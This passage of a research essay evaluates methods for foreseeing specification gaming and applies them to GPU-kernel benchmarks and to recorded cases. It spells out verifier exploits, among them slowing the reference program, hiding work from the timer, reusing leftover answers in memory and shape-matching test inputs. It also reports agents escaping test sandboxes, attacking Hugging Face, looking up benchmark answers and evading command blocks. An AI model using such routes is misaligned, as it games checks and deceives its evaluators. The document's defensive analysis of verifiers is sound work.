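*Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) uses morphological analysis to map possible futures of advanced AI. Its grid has 14 parameters, called dimensions in the paper, including how suddenly capabilities grow, who develops the technology, how countries compete and how strong international governance is. Four dimensions have four possible conditions and ten have three, so there are 4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544 combinations. The paper's text gives the total number of conditions as 47, but this product and the published results both imply 46.

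The team then surveyed AI researchers, risk analysts, academics and members of online forums about AI safety. It received 42 completed surveys on impact and 79 on likelihood. Participants rated each condition separately. They gave the highest impact rating to a fast takeoff, meaning a sudden jump in AI capabilities (0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1), followed by an arms race (0.86) and AI systems that seek influence (0.84). They rated advanced AI coming from the United States or Europe as the most likely condition (0.78).

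Zwicky would have looked for sets of 14 conditions that hold together. Kilian and colleagues instead paired the conditions and averaged the two ratings in each pair. They removed redundant and inconsistent pairs and were left with 1,120. That total must include repeats, since 46 conditions can form only 1,035 different pairs. A clustering algorithm then sorted the pairs into four groups with similar scores, and the team wrote a scenario around each group:

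- In *Balancing Act*, countries turn inward and advanced AI arrives slowly, after about 2062.
- In *Accelerating Change*, technology companies gain power faster than institutions can adapt.
- In *Shadow Intelligent Networks*, general abilities emerge from many connected systems, none of which is very capable alone.
- In *Emergence*, an arms race leads to a sudden, centralised breakthrough outside the West before 2042.

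Averaging likelihoods reveals little about whether two conditions are compatible. Participants gave a fast takeoff a likelihood of 0.45 and a wait of more than 40 years a likelihood of 0.43. The average is 0.44 whether or not the two are compatible, and the team found a strong negative correlation between them. The four scenarios run roughly from low impact to high, as one would expect from grouping conditions by score. One of them, *Accelerating Change*, combines improving safety standards with fierce competition. Kilian and colleagues value such unusual mixtures, but this one could simply result from grouping middling scores.

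The study examined the course of world events, not scoring rules. Its entries closest to specification gaming are conditions such as "goal alignment", which are even broader than a flaw class because they don't identify what kind of weakness an objective has. The study is evidence that a grid can organise expert opinion about AI, but it provides no evidence about how many gaming routes a grid would find.

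### Covering every pair of settings

In design-space enumeration, a computer usually generates the possibilities. When there are too many to generate them all, it generates a sample instead. Combinatorial testing, a method from software testing, chooses a sample with a known guarantee.

Suppose a program has four settings with three values each. Like the garden, it has 81 combinations and 54 pairs of values. If faults occur when two settings clash, the tester doesn't need all 81 combinations, only a set of tests in which every pair appears at least once. Each test contains six pairs, so at least nine tests are necessary. Nine are also enough:

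| Test | Setting A | Setting B | Setting C | Setting D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 9 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Any two columns together contain all nine pairs of values. Testers call such a table a covering array. A larger array can cover every triple, or every set of four. The share of combinations that need testing shrinks quickly as the number of settings grows. For example, ten on/off settings have 1,024 combinations, but 13 well-chosen tests cover every triple.

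Whether pairs or triples are enough depends on how many factors it takes to trigger a real fault. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo examined this in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), using fault records from several kinds of software. In medical devices, a single factor triggered 66 percent of the faults, and one or two factors triggered 97 percent. Faults in a web browser more often required a combination of factors. A single factor triggered only 29 percent of them, up to two triggered 76 percent, and up to three triggered 95 percent. No fault in the study needed more than six factors.

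These are only the faults that somebody noticed. A fault that needs eight factors at once might go unreported for years, because ordinary users would hardly ever trigger it. An optimizer may run millions of attempts, so it could reach combinations that users don't. An array strong enough to catch ordinary bugs may therefore be too weak to catch gaming, although nobody seems to have measured how many factors a typical gaming route involves.

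The tester also has to recognise a fault when one occurs. This is easy if the program crashes, but in a case of gaming the verifier reports success, so the tester needs another way to tell whether the result is correct.

### Reading incentives off a diagram

A grid treats all parameters alike, but an agent's decision can influence only some of them, and only some of them affect its reward. *Agent Incentives: A Causal Perspective* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses a causal influence diagram to find the parameters that meet both conditions. The diagram shows the agent's decision, the reward and the relevant variables in the environment, with arrows from each to whatever it directly affects. The analyst looks for variables on a path of arrows from the decision to the reward, because the agent may gain by controlling them.

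Suppose a cleaning robot earns reward when its camera shows no dirt. Three variables affect what the camera shows: the dirt on the floor, the direction of the camera and the daylight in the room. The robot can vacuum and turn its camera, but it cannot change the daylight.

| Variable | Arrow from the decision? | Arrow to the reward? | Might the robot gain by controlling it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt on the floor | Yes | Yes | Yes, as intended |
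| Camera direction | Yes | Yes | Yes, by looking away from the dirt |
| Daylight | No | Yes | No |

The diagram doesn't mark which of the two "yes" entries is gaming, so the analyst has to know that the aim was a clean floor, not a well-placed camera. Daylight is harmless only if the diagram is correct. If the robot can reach the curtains, the diagram needs an arrow from the decision to the daylight, and darkening the room becomes another possible way to score.

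Everitt and colleagues call such a motive an instrumental control incentive. For a diagram with one decision, they prove that an incentive to control a variable is possible exactly when a path runs from the decision through that variable to the reward. Such a path doesn't guarantee the incentive, because an arrow shows that one thing may affect another but not by how much. For example, if the camera's lens is wide enough to cover the whole floor whichever way the camera points, turning it gains nothing.

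The diagram can also suggest repairs, since removing an arrow may break the path. In one of the paper's examples, a system chooses posts for a user and earns reward for clicks. The posts can change the user's opinions, which affect clicks, so the system may gain by changing those opinions. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. The posts can still change the user's opinions, but the system no longer gains from that.

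For the robot, the diagram identifies the camera's direction as a concern. This is more specific than a flaw class, but it isn't yet a route, because it doesn't specify whether the robot would face a wall, look at the ceiling or watch a patch of floor it had already cleaned.

### What the analyst has to know beforehand

| Method | What the analyst must supply | What an omission does |
|---|---|---|
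| Morphological analysis | Parameters, their values, and a judgement on each pair | A missing value or a wrongly struck pair removes every combination that contains it |
| Combinatorial testing | Settings and their values, a system that runs, and a way to recognise failure | A fault that needs an unlisted setting, or more factors than the array covers, may never appear |
| Causal influence diagram | The variables, the arrows between them, and what the reward depends on | A missing arrow can hide a variable that the agent could exploit |

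Morphological analysis can begin earliest because it requires only people who understand the problem, but it depends heavily on their opinions about what is possible. With a covering array, nobody has to judge which pairs are dangerous, because the tests try them all. But the tests can't run until the system is built, and each one takes time and computing power.

The diagram is quick to read, but it is hard to know where the arrows go. An unnecessary arrow leads to a false alarm, which the analyst can investigate and dismiss, whereas a missing arrow produces no warning. An analyst looking for gaming should therefore draw the arrow when in doubt, just as an analyst filling in a grid should hesitate before striking out a pair.

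None of these methods includes a way to identify the parameters, settings or variables. An AFD analyst's list of resources is one possible source. For example, someone who listed everything in the cleaning robot's room would probably include the curtains, even if they hadn't thought about daylight.

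## What do the methods produce when applied to one specification?

A GPU kernel is a small program that does arithmetic on a graphics chip, and machine learning depends on fast ones. Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *KernelBench*, built a benchmark of 250 tasks in which a language model has to write them. In each task the model receives a reference program written with PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and has to produce a faster program that does the same calculation. The verifier runs both programs on five random inputs and compares their outputs. It also times them. If the outputs match, the program's speedup is

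reference's running time ÷ program's own running time.

Ouyang and colleagues count the tasks on which the speedup exceeds a chosen threshold. Dai, Wu and colleagues point out in *CUDA Agent* (2026) that developers who train models to write kernels have often used the speedup itself as the reward. The example here also uses the speedup as the reward.

Slowing the reference can raise the score more than speeding up the program can. Suppose both programs take 10 milliseconds and the chip needs at least 2 milliseconds for the calculation. Without gaming, the highest possible score is 5. But if something slows the reference to one second, the unimproved program scores 100, and a slower reference would raise the score further.

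The lists below are illustrations, written with knowledge of the published exploits. They show how each method applies to a real specification, but not how much it would have revealed before those exploits were known.

### Reversed TRIZ

The intended solution is a program that does the same calculation as the reference on any valid input, but faster. The inverted problem is to raise the score while the program stays slow, using only what the program can access.

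Five resources are easy to name. They are the clock, the reference program, the output check (which tolerates small numerical differences), the test inputs, and the process in which both programs run, with its shared memory and settings. The analyst then tries inventive principles on each resource:

| Inventive principle | Resource | Route it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Do it the other way round | Reference program | Slow the reference instead of speeding up the program |
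| Do it the other way round | Test inputs | Change the inputs to suit the program |
| Act in advance | Output check | Work out the answer while no clock is running and return it later |
| Take out the troublesome part | Clock | Move the slow work to where the clock doesn't count it |
| Use a copy | Shared process | Hand in the reference's own answer, left over in memory |
| Do slightly less than required | Output check | Compute only enough of the answer to pass |

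Five principles and five resources make 25 pairs, some of which don't suggest a way to game the specification. For example, removing part of the reference program would speed up the reference and lower the score.

The list of resources also suggests two routes without the use of any principle. First, the reference may already be slower than it needs to be, and if so, an ordinary program looks fast by comparison. Second, an analyst who lists fields, as Kosse did for the furnace door, would include heat. A chip that gets too hot may reduce its own speed, so a program that left the chip hot might slow the reference if it ran next.

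### A grid of 36 cells

The morphological grid starts with the four quantities that determine the score: the program's time, the reference's time, the program's output and the expected output, which comes from the reference. The optimizer might alter each one by changing the computation, the measurement or something the two programs share, either while the program loads, during the output check or during the timed runs. That makes 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 cells. Checking pairs of values instead of whole cells saves almost no work in a grid this small, because there are 33 pairs.

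The verifier compares outputs only during the output check, so neither output matters during the timed runs. Striking out the two pairs that combine an output with the timed runs removes six cells and leaves 30. A program can still gain by returning nonsense during the timed runs because that saves time, but the grid covers this under the program's time.

It would be a mistake to strike out two more pairs just because no clock runs during the output check and neither time seems able to change then. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), which describes a later benchmark for GPU kernels, reports agents whose programs computed the answer once during the output check, stored it, and returned the stored copy when the clock was running. Striking them out would be the newcomers' error that Ritchey describes, since the output check affects the program's time only indirectly, through memory.

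Many of the 30 cells differ only in their moment. Merging those leaves 12 routes:

| Quantity | Change the computation | Change the measuring | Change something shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program's time | Skip work after passing the output check | Do the work where the clock doesn't count it | Store the answer and return it during the timed runs |
| Reference's time | Make the reference do extra work | Make the clock record too much time for the reference | Leave the machine in a slower setting for the reference |
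| Program's output | Use a shortcut that is right only for the test inputs | Make the comparison accept wrong answers | Hand in the reference's leftover answer |
| Expected output | Make the reference compute something easier | Swap the answer that the comparison reads | Overwrite the inputs before the reference reads them |

### The causal diagram

The causal diagram, shown here as a table, has seven variables between the submitted program and the score. All seven affect the score, but only some have an arrow leading to them from the program.

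| Variable | What it affects | Arrow from the program, as designed | Arrow if both programs share a process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program's running time | Program's recorded time | Yes | Yes |
| Program's output | Result of the output check | Yes | Yes |
| Reference's running time | Reference's recorded time | No | Yes |
| Expected output | Result of the output check | No | Yes |
| Clock | Both recorded times | No | Yes |
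| Test inputs | Both outputs and both running times | No | Yes |
| Comparison rule | Result of the output check | No | Yes |

The designers presumably pictured the third column, where the reference's running time cannot be changed, just as the cleaning robot could not change the daylight. The fourth column has five more arrows, all because the two programs run in the same process.

The diagram doesn't show whether a variable should go up or down, so the analyst still has to work that out from the formula. If the clock runs at half speed throughout, both recorded times are halved and the ratio doesn't change, so a program gains from the clock only by distorting one of the two measurements.

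The diagram is more useful for finding repairs. *SOL-ExecBench* separates the reference, which defines the right answer, from a scoring baseline, whose running time is fixed before anyone submits a program. Let T be the program's time, B the baseline's time and L the shortest time the hardware would allow. The score is

(B − L) ÷ ((T − L) + (B − L)).

If B is 100 and L is 50, a program that takes 100 scores 0.5, one that takes 75 scores 0.67, and one that takes 50 scores 1. Slowing the reference gains nothing, because its time no longer appears in the formula. A time below L triggers an inspection. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* recommends a similar check. In its example, multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices on one type of Nvidia chip must take at least about 0.138 milliseconds. On its own, though, such a limit checks only the program's time, so a program that slows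 the reference can report its own time honestly and pass.

Limiting the reward doesn't remove the arrow either. Dai and colleagues replaced the raw speedup with four reward levels. A correct program gets the top level if it is more than 5 percent faster than PyTorch in both of PyTorch's usual modes. This removes the incentive for absurd speedup ratios, but a program that only matches the reference's speed could still reach the top level by slowing both reference runs by about 5.3 percent.

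### The lists against the reported exploits

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) collects 15 ways of gaming KernelBench from public reports. On a fairly generous reading, 14 of them fit somewhere in the grid. Whoever chose the rows and columns had already read about the exploits, so this count doesn't measure recall.

Both TRIZ and the grid produced the most common routes. One is to run the work on a separate queue that the timer doesn't cover. *CUDA-L1* (2025) reports that 82 of the 250 programs from an early training run did this, which gave an apparent overall speedup of 18 times. Both lists also include returning the answer that the reference left in memory. According to *Kevin* (2025), KernelBench's verifier ran the reference immediately before the tested program, which could receive the same memory with the answer still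 in it. A program that computed only part of the output could therefore pass.

The repair in *Kevin* was to run the tested program first. That blocks the exploit in one cell of the grid but makes the exploit in another easier, because a program that runs first can overwrite the inputs before the reference reads them. One of the 15 public exploits works this way. The verifier in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) instead keeps the reference's answer in memory until the comparison is over, so the tested program never receives that memory. A developer who had written out the whole grid could check each repair against the neighbouring cells.

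*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) contains a simple example of the shortcut that works only on the test inputs. The program had to turn negative numbers into zeros and leave the others alone, but none of the test inputs was negative. GPT-5.5 wrote a program that recognised the shape of the test data and returned the data unchanged, for a reported speedup of 374 times.

Only TRIZ's resource list led to the idea that the reference might already be slow. The grid missed this because it covers quantities that the optimizer could alter, and here the optimizer alters nothing. Zhang and colleagues found that this flaw mattered more than the shortcuts. KernelBench times the reference without a faster arithmetic mode, which modern Nvidia chips support and a programmer can switch on with a single setting. Switching it on changed the results for 21.2 percent of the problems, while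 stricter output tests alone changed them for 11.6 percent. With both corrections, the best model's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its programs were typically slower than PyTorch. Whether using the faster mode counts as gaming is debatable, since a sensible programmer would use it too.

The other routes that only one method produced are harder to judge:

- Heat came only from TRIZ, and none of the 15 exploits uses it. *SOL-ExecBench* locks the chip's frequency to make timings repeatable, which would probably prevent it. Even on an unlocked chip, the effect would presumably be small.
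- Three routes came only from the grid and match none of the 15: making the comparison accept wrong answers, making the reference compute something easier, and swapping the expected answer. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* describes a check that rejects programs that modify the reference or the evaluation code, so its designers evidently thought such routes possible.
- The grid's route of recording too much time for the reference has only weak support. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) describes an agent that added 50 milliseconds to the baseline's time, but the example is a reconstruction of recurring patterns, not the log of an actual run.
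- The diagram produced no route that the other two lacked.

A route may work even if no agent has used it, so the unreported routes are not necessarily false alarms. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a task in which an agent had to write a fast program for matching records from two tables. The program could have read the expected results from a folder, but the agent ignored them and wrote a genuine solution. Someone would have to try each route against the verifier to find out which ones are false alarms.

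All three methods missed programs that call PyTorch's own operation instead of containing a new kernel. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) identifies six types of hack, and several are variations on this. In one, the program calls the standard operation and then passes the result through a custom kernel that only copies it. In another, the program defines a kernel but never uses it. These programs return correct answers and needn't distort either time. They break the rule that the model should write the kernel itself, but the formula doesn't include that rule. The success scenario above also left it out. If the scenario had read "a new kernel that does the calculation in less time", the analyst would have had a reason to ask how a program might only appear to contain one.

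One of the 15 may not be gaming. Some tasks include steps that don't affect the result, and a program that skips them gives the same output much faster. Zhong and colleagues list this as a hack, but many programmers would call it a good optimization.

### The route that 49 attempts missed

Zhong and colleagues had language models attack KernelBench's verifier so that other models could repair it. Some attackers could read the verifier's source code and others could not. On a task called 3D average pooling, an attacker with the source code exploited the fact that the speedup ratio was "attackable from either side" by slowing the reference program. It located that program in memory and made it do useless work before each timed call, which led the verifier to report a speedup of 93,862 times.

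None of 49 unconstrained blind attempts used this route, whereas attackers with the source used it successfully twice. Yet the blind attackers had the information they needed to think of it, since their prompt included the formula, with the reference's time in the numerator, and the fact that the score had no upper limit. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that a blind attacker could in principle have reached the idea by reasoning about the formula.

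In the same prompt, the attackers were also told to minimise their own measured running time, which directs attention to the bottom of the fraction. A systematic reading of the formula corrects for this, because the reference's time gets a row in the grid and a place in the diagram whether or not anybody finds it promising. The analyst then has to consider how that time could grow. The TRIZ instruction to do things the other way round leads to the same question. The result therefore gives some indirect support for going through a specification term by term.

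The support is weak, for several reasons:

- Zhong and colleagues don't report how many attempts the attackers with the source made, so nobody can compare the two success rates.
- The paper is inconsistent about the 49 attempts. One passage places them on the pooling task, but the results section describes 49 blind attempts on a different task, multiplying square matrices.
- The blind attackers may not have needed the route. In the results section, 76 percent of one model's blind attempts on the unrepaired verifier succeeded by some means. The attackers with the source worked through repeated rounds in which other models had already blocked earlier exploits, so they had more reason to look for something unusual.

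The comparison also doesn't test TRIZ, a grid or a causal diagram, because no attacker used any of them. The successful attackers had extra information instead. A test of these methods would give one group the formula and a method, and another group only the formula, then compare what they listed before either saw an exploit.

The general idea was not new either. One of the 15 public exploits turns on the faster arithmetic mode for the program's own run and turns it off before the reference runs. Zhong and colleagues sampled results for the simplest tasks in the public archive of Dai and colleagues' system, and at least nine out of ten fitted this pattern. They describe the exploit as handicapping the reference. If the mode was off to begin with, however, the reference runs no slower than usual, and the program benefits from the same weak baseline that Zhang and colleagues measured. Either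 way, a system trained by reinforcement learning had apparently found a way to benefit from the top of the fraction without anyone pointing it out.

It is also unsafe to assume that an optimizer cannot see how it is evaluated. In *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues describe programming competitions in which the evaluation code was public. Before they added defences, 4,889 of 141,800 submissions were hacks.

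The attacker in the pooling task had to find the reference in memory and change it without breaking the output check. A developer with "make the reference do extra work" on a list could have skipped that step and gone straight to the repair, keeping the reference out of the program's reach. After Zhong and colleagues' repairs, the final verifier runs the reference and the program in separate processes.

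## Would the methods have listed the gaming cases on record?

All the exploits in the kernel example came from one benchmark. A wider check is to take cases from many kinds of system and estimate how much of each case an analyst could have written down before the optimizer ran. Three overlapping collections have enough cases for this.

### Who collected the cases, and how

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) is a "greatest hits" collection of 32 anecdotes about programs that evolve inside a computer, chosen from 90 submissions to a call on the field's mailing lists. Some describe gaming, while others describe results that were better than expected or that resembled something in nature.

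Victoria Krakovna's master list began with 30 examples in April 2018, and anyone could propose more through an online form. An undated copy, *Specification Gaming Examples*, includes a case from 2021, so the list kept growing after Krakovna and colleagues counted around 60 cases in 2020.

Dharna and colleagues published 26 anecdotes in August 2026. Researchers supplied new first-hand accounts for 16 of them, and the other 10 came from interviews, papers and posts. The collection mostly leaves out staged tests of whether a model will misbehave.

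These three samples are not independent. At least 12 entries in the copy of Krakovna's list come from Lehman and colleagues, and five more cases, including the boat and the claw, also appear in Dharna and colleagues' paper. Krakovna, Lehman and Clune all co-wrote that paper.

All three collections favour surprises. Dharna and colleagues asked for stories in which AI "surprised its creators", and also approached researchers who had told them such stories over drinks. There is no story to submit if a developer foresees a route and blocks it, or if nobody notices the gaming, and people seldom retell dull cases. The collections therefore consist largely of routes that somebody failed to foresee, and a list would probably include a smaller share of them than of gaming cases in general.

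### Seven cases within an analyst's reach

The coding of the twelve cases below is an original illustration. None of the collections assigns resources, principles or grades to its cases, and every outcome was already known when the cases were coded. A case is graded "exploit" only if someone could easily have built the trick by hand and scored it with the existing verifier before the run.

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks. The score was a creature's average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, and Sims hoped for limbs or snake-like movement. Instead, the creatures grew tall and rigid and fell over. This was predictable from simple arithmetic. If a pole h metres tall topples without slipping, its centre moves h/2 metres sideways, which is an average speed of h/20 metres per second over ten seconds, so doubling the height doubles the score.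 Anyone who listed gravity as a resource could have tested this by putting a pole in the simulator.

GenProg, an evolutionary program that repairs other programs, had to fix a faulty sorting program. The tests checked whether the output was in sorted order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, which passed because an empty list contains nothing out of order.

A system called ACES used one language model to write programming puzzles and a second to label the skills each puzzle needed. The aim was to fill an archive with puzzles covering every combination of skills. The first model began adding comments that listed impressive skills to simple code that didn't use them, and the second copied those skills into its labels. A developer could have found this flaw by pasting a false comment above a trivial puzzle.

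Peter Whidden trained an agent to play *Pokémon Red* and rewarded it for reaching screens unlike those it had already seen, so that it would explore. The agent stayed in the first town beside animated water and flowers, which kept producing new images. Anyone who left the character there by hand and checked the reward would have found the problem. Researchers also already knew it as the "noisy TV" problem.

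The next three would have been harder to try out. Charles Ofria wanted to study digital organisms without letting them evolve to replicate faster. His system tested each mutant separately and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The test always used the same inputs, and the organisms evolved to recognise them and stop replicating during the test. Comparing the test with the normal environment would have exposed the fixed inputs. When Ofria varied them, the organisms evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that speed up replication, so some passed by chance.

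In a set of battles based on *StarCraft II*, the designers wanted agents to defeat the enemy but rewarded them for damaging its health or shields. Some enemies' shields grow back, so the agents let them recover and then damaged them again. The game's rules contain everything needed to predict this. A similar case, the boat that circled to hit reappearing targets, had been public since 2016, three years before the paper on these battles.

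The last of the seven cases involves a controller for a fusion reactor, which learned to keep the plasma stable by using magnetic coils intended for another purpose. This put so much mechanical strain on the machine that the physicists asked the team not to do it again. The physicists already knew those coils were a bad choice. An analyst going through the machine's parts with them could have asked about each coil.

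### Five cases with a hidden resource

In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. Programs scored better if they kept the forces on the aircraft, cable and pilot low. Some evolved programs applied a force so large that the simulator couldn't store the number, which rolled over to zero and earned a perfect score. An analyst could have written "the simulator may be wrong at extreme values", but finding where it went wrong required reading or testing the force calculation.

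Some simulator faults are easier to spot than this one. Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that saved computing time by using larger time steps for bodies with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, sank into the floor between steps and bounced along as the simulator pushed them out. Whoever wrote that shortcut could have drawn an arrow from body size to time step before the first run.

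Jon Bird and Paul Layzell tried to evolve a circuit that oscillates 25,000 times a second without the capacitors that usually set the frequency. The score also rewarded any output, including noise, and it sampled the signal for only 2 milliseconds, or about 50 cycles. The resulting circuit worked as a radio, picking up signals from nearby computers. TRIZ's list of fields would prompt an analyst to consider electromagnetic waves, but would be unlikely to lead them to predict that the circuit board's tracks would work as an aerial.

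One task in the dungeon game *NetHack* is to reach the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. The check for success looked for the Oracle's image next to the agent. The agent stayed on the first level and ate a yellow mould that causes hallucinations, which make monsters change appearance at random until one looks like the Oracle. It passed the check this way 40 percent of the time. Someone reading the check could have identified the class of flaw, which was testing for an image rather than for the Oracle itself. An expert player might also have thought of using hallucinations to exploit it.

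The other two cases are from 2026. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarises OpenAI's explanation of why several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins. OpenAI had built a reward model, a model that scores text, to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. It gave higher scores to replies that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained with it learned to mention these creatures, and OpenAI then trained new models on their outputs, which strengthened the habit.

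A developer could easily have written "the reward model may favour some irrelevant feature", but no principle leads from that entry to goblins. Enumeration might have found the preference for goblins. Because the reward model could be run before training, a developer could have inserted thousands of different words into the same replies and looked for unexpected jumps in the score. This would work only for quirks as simple as a single word.

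In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested attacked several victims, including Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks. The tests were supposed to measure what the models could do inside a closed environment. Rogero describes the attack as an apparent attempt to cheat on the tests, whereas METR's investigation found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

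Before any of this happened, an analyst could have named the general flaw, which is that the agents might be able to reach something outside the test. By early July OpenAI also knew, as Rogero recounts, that models had been exploiting an internal software management system for over two months, at first to exchange messages and later with administrator control. It learned of this only when the system crashed. The company removed the models' access, patched the weaknesses and continued training. Within days the models found another way to communicate through the same system, and soon afterwards they reached the internet. It was by then an obvious prediction that the models would use this system again, but not that they would attack a particular outside company.

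| Case | Resource | Prompt that fits | Highest grade in reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling creatures | Gravity, body height | Act in advance | Exploit |
| Sorting program | Empty output | Do slightly less than required | Exploit |
| Puzzle labels | Comments in the code | Use a copy | Exploit |
| *Pokémon* flowers | Animated scenery | Let something already there do the work | Exploit |
| Playing dead | Fixed test inputs | Behave differently in different places | Route |
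| *StarCraft* shields | Regrowth over time | Repeat at intervals | Route |
| Fusion coils | Coils meant for another job | Make one part do several jobs | Route |
| *NetHack* Oracle | Hallucinated image | Use a copy | Flaw class |
| Aircraft brake | Limit on stored numbers | Do more than required | Flaw class |
| Evolved radio | Radio waves in the laboratory | Take out the troublesome part | Flaw class |
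| Goblins | Quirk of the reward model | Grid cell: wording of the reply × reward model's score | Flaw class |
| Hugging Face | Shared software, internet | Use an intermediary | Flaw class |

A different choice of cases would give a different count, so seven out of twelve is not an estimate of recall. The resource column is more informative. When the resource appeared in a rulebook, a test script or a list of parts, an analyst who named it had nearly found the route. The principle added little. For example, "Act in advance" suggests falling over only to someone who is already thinking about gravity and tall bodies.

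### Principles that fit everything

Every row in the table has a prompt that fits. This would be impressive if the prompts did not also fit other kinds of behaviour, so the same principles need to be tested on solutions that developers welcomed. Dharna and colleagues describe several such solutions.

Libratus, a poker program, beat leading professionals partly by betting far more than players usually do, sometimes around $10,000 when the pot held about $100. Agents trained to account for how their opponents learn rediscovered tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then repeating the other player's last move. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes and improves programs, found record solutions to a problem about arranging points in a grid. One of its programs treated positions four apart the same way, which revealed a symmetry that the researchers then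 used.

The fourth example is a program by Mario Krenn that designed experiments with entangled photons. Krenn gave it two crystals that each produce photon pairs with three possible states, and assumed that the entanglement could have at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions. The program reached 10. In its design, all the photons come from one crystal or all from the other, and the experiment does not determine which, so their origin adds a dimension.

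| Principle | Gaming | Welcome solution |
|---|---|---|
| Do more than required | Braking force that overflows the simulator | Libratus's oversized bets |
| Use a copy | Hallucinated image of the Oracle | Repeating the other player's last move |
| Repeat at intervals | Damaging shields that grow back | A rule that repeats every four positions |
| Make one part do several jobs | Fusion coils used for another purpose | Crystals whose identity also carries information |

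The principles fit both columns equally well, so a good fit is no evidence that a behaviour is gaming. This is partly because there are so many principles. If each of the 40 had a 5 percent chance of seeming to fit any given behaviour, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would seem to fit is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87 percent. At 10 percent each, it is over 98 percent. One behaviour can also fit several principles, so two people coding the same case might well disagree. The falling creatures could equally go under "move into another dimension", because they use height instead of length, or under "do more than required", because they are far taller than a walking animal needs to be.

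The resource used doesn't separate the columns either. Krenn had not thought of the photons' origin as something the program could use, just as Bird and Layzell had not thought of the radio waves. But physicists could analyse Krenn's design and confirm that it produced what he had asked for. The same system can produce both kinds of result, as FunSearch did. On other occasions it found where the correct answer was stored in the computer's memory and altered it to make the task easier.

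A defender of TRIZ could fairly reply that the principles are supposed to produce ideas, not classify them, and that a prompt that fits everything may still make somebody think of falling over. If so, matching principles to past cases cannot show that the method works. Judging it requires finding out whether an analyst who doesn't know the outcome would get from the prompt to the route, and how many useless ideas would come with it.

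### A test without hindsight

People tend to overestimate how predictable an event was once they know that it happened, a tendency called hindsight bias. Before telling their stories, Lehman and colleagues warn readers about this bias and ask them to make allowances for experimenters who failed to anticipate what may look obvious in retrospect. The same bias could have affected the grades in the coding above. For example, the speed of a falling pole is easy to calculate, but someone must first think of considering a falling pole rather than a hopping, rolling or wriggling body.

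The experimenters' surprise doesn't show that the methods would have missed these cases. Lehman and colleagues are probably right that experimenters can report their own surprise reliably. But an experimenter who didn't expect a result might still have found it by spending an hour on a list, and the anecdotes don't mention anyone who made one.

In a blind test, analysts would get the specification, the code and a description of the environment exactly as they were before the run. They would write their lists, stating each entry as a flaw class or a route, and hand them in before learning anything about the outcome. Other people, who don't know which method produced which list, would then decide whether any entry matches what the optimizer did.

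These judges also need decoys, or a vague list will score well. A decoy might be an invented route that looks plausible but earns nothing when tried. Suppose there are 30 specifications, each with one real route and one decoy. A list that matches 20 real routes and 18 decoys contains little information, because its entries are so broad that they match decoys almost as often as real routes. A list that matches 12 real routes and 2 decoys has lower recall but is much more useful. Adding a few welcome solutions, such as Krenn's, would show whether the analysts can also tell a loophole from a discovery.

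The famous cases are no use for this test because anyone who works on the subject has heard of the boat, and language models have presumably read about it many times. The submissions that Lehman and colleagues left out would be better material, and since they didn't make the "greatest hits", they may also be less extreme. Dharna and colleagues keep a public repository that accepts new anecdotes. Each new story could serve as a test if contributors first submitted only the specification and disclosed the outcome later. It would be best to collect lists for systems that nobody has trained yet, because even the organisers wouldn't know the outcome and so couldn't leak it.

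### Old lists and new agents

Even a list that did well on old cases might do badly on new ones. In Rogero's account, gaming has progressed from simple exploits, which early algorithms found more or less by accident, to deliberate cheating and then to coordinated cyberattacks. The examples from 2026 include:

- In March Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then looked for the answers online and decoded them. Two attempts succeeded and sixteen failed.
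- In June the software company Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a programming benchmark. The reviewer judged that 63 percent of the successful ones had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.
- When developers of the Qwen models blocked certain commands for reaching GitHub, a site that hosts code, the agents tried to get around the block with other commands.

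MIRI campaigns against the development of superhuman AI, and someone writing a review to show growing sophistication will naturally pick striking cases. Rogero does report mixed evidence on the separate question of whether more capable models game more often. Two studies found that they generally do, each with an exception for one company's models, and a third found the opposite.

Some of the change also reflects what developers now let their systems access. Sims's creatures could not have looked up an answer online. Earlier optimizers also found a second route after somebody closed the first. In 2008 Peter Krcah tried to evolve creatures that jumped, scoring them by the highest point their centre of gravity reached, and got tall towers that didn't move. He then scored them by the height of the block that had started nearest the ground, and got creatures that were mostly a long pole and turned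 upside down. A group of physicists looking for low-energy arrangements of carbon got a solution with every atom in the same place. They corrected their model, got another impossible solution and ended the collaboration.

Many newer cases have a close relative among the older ones:

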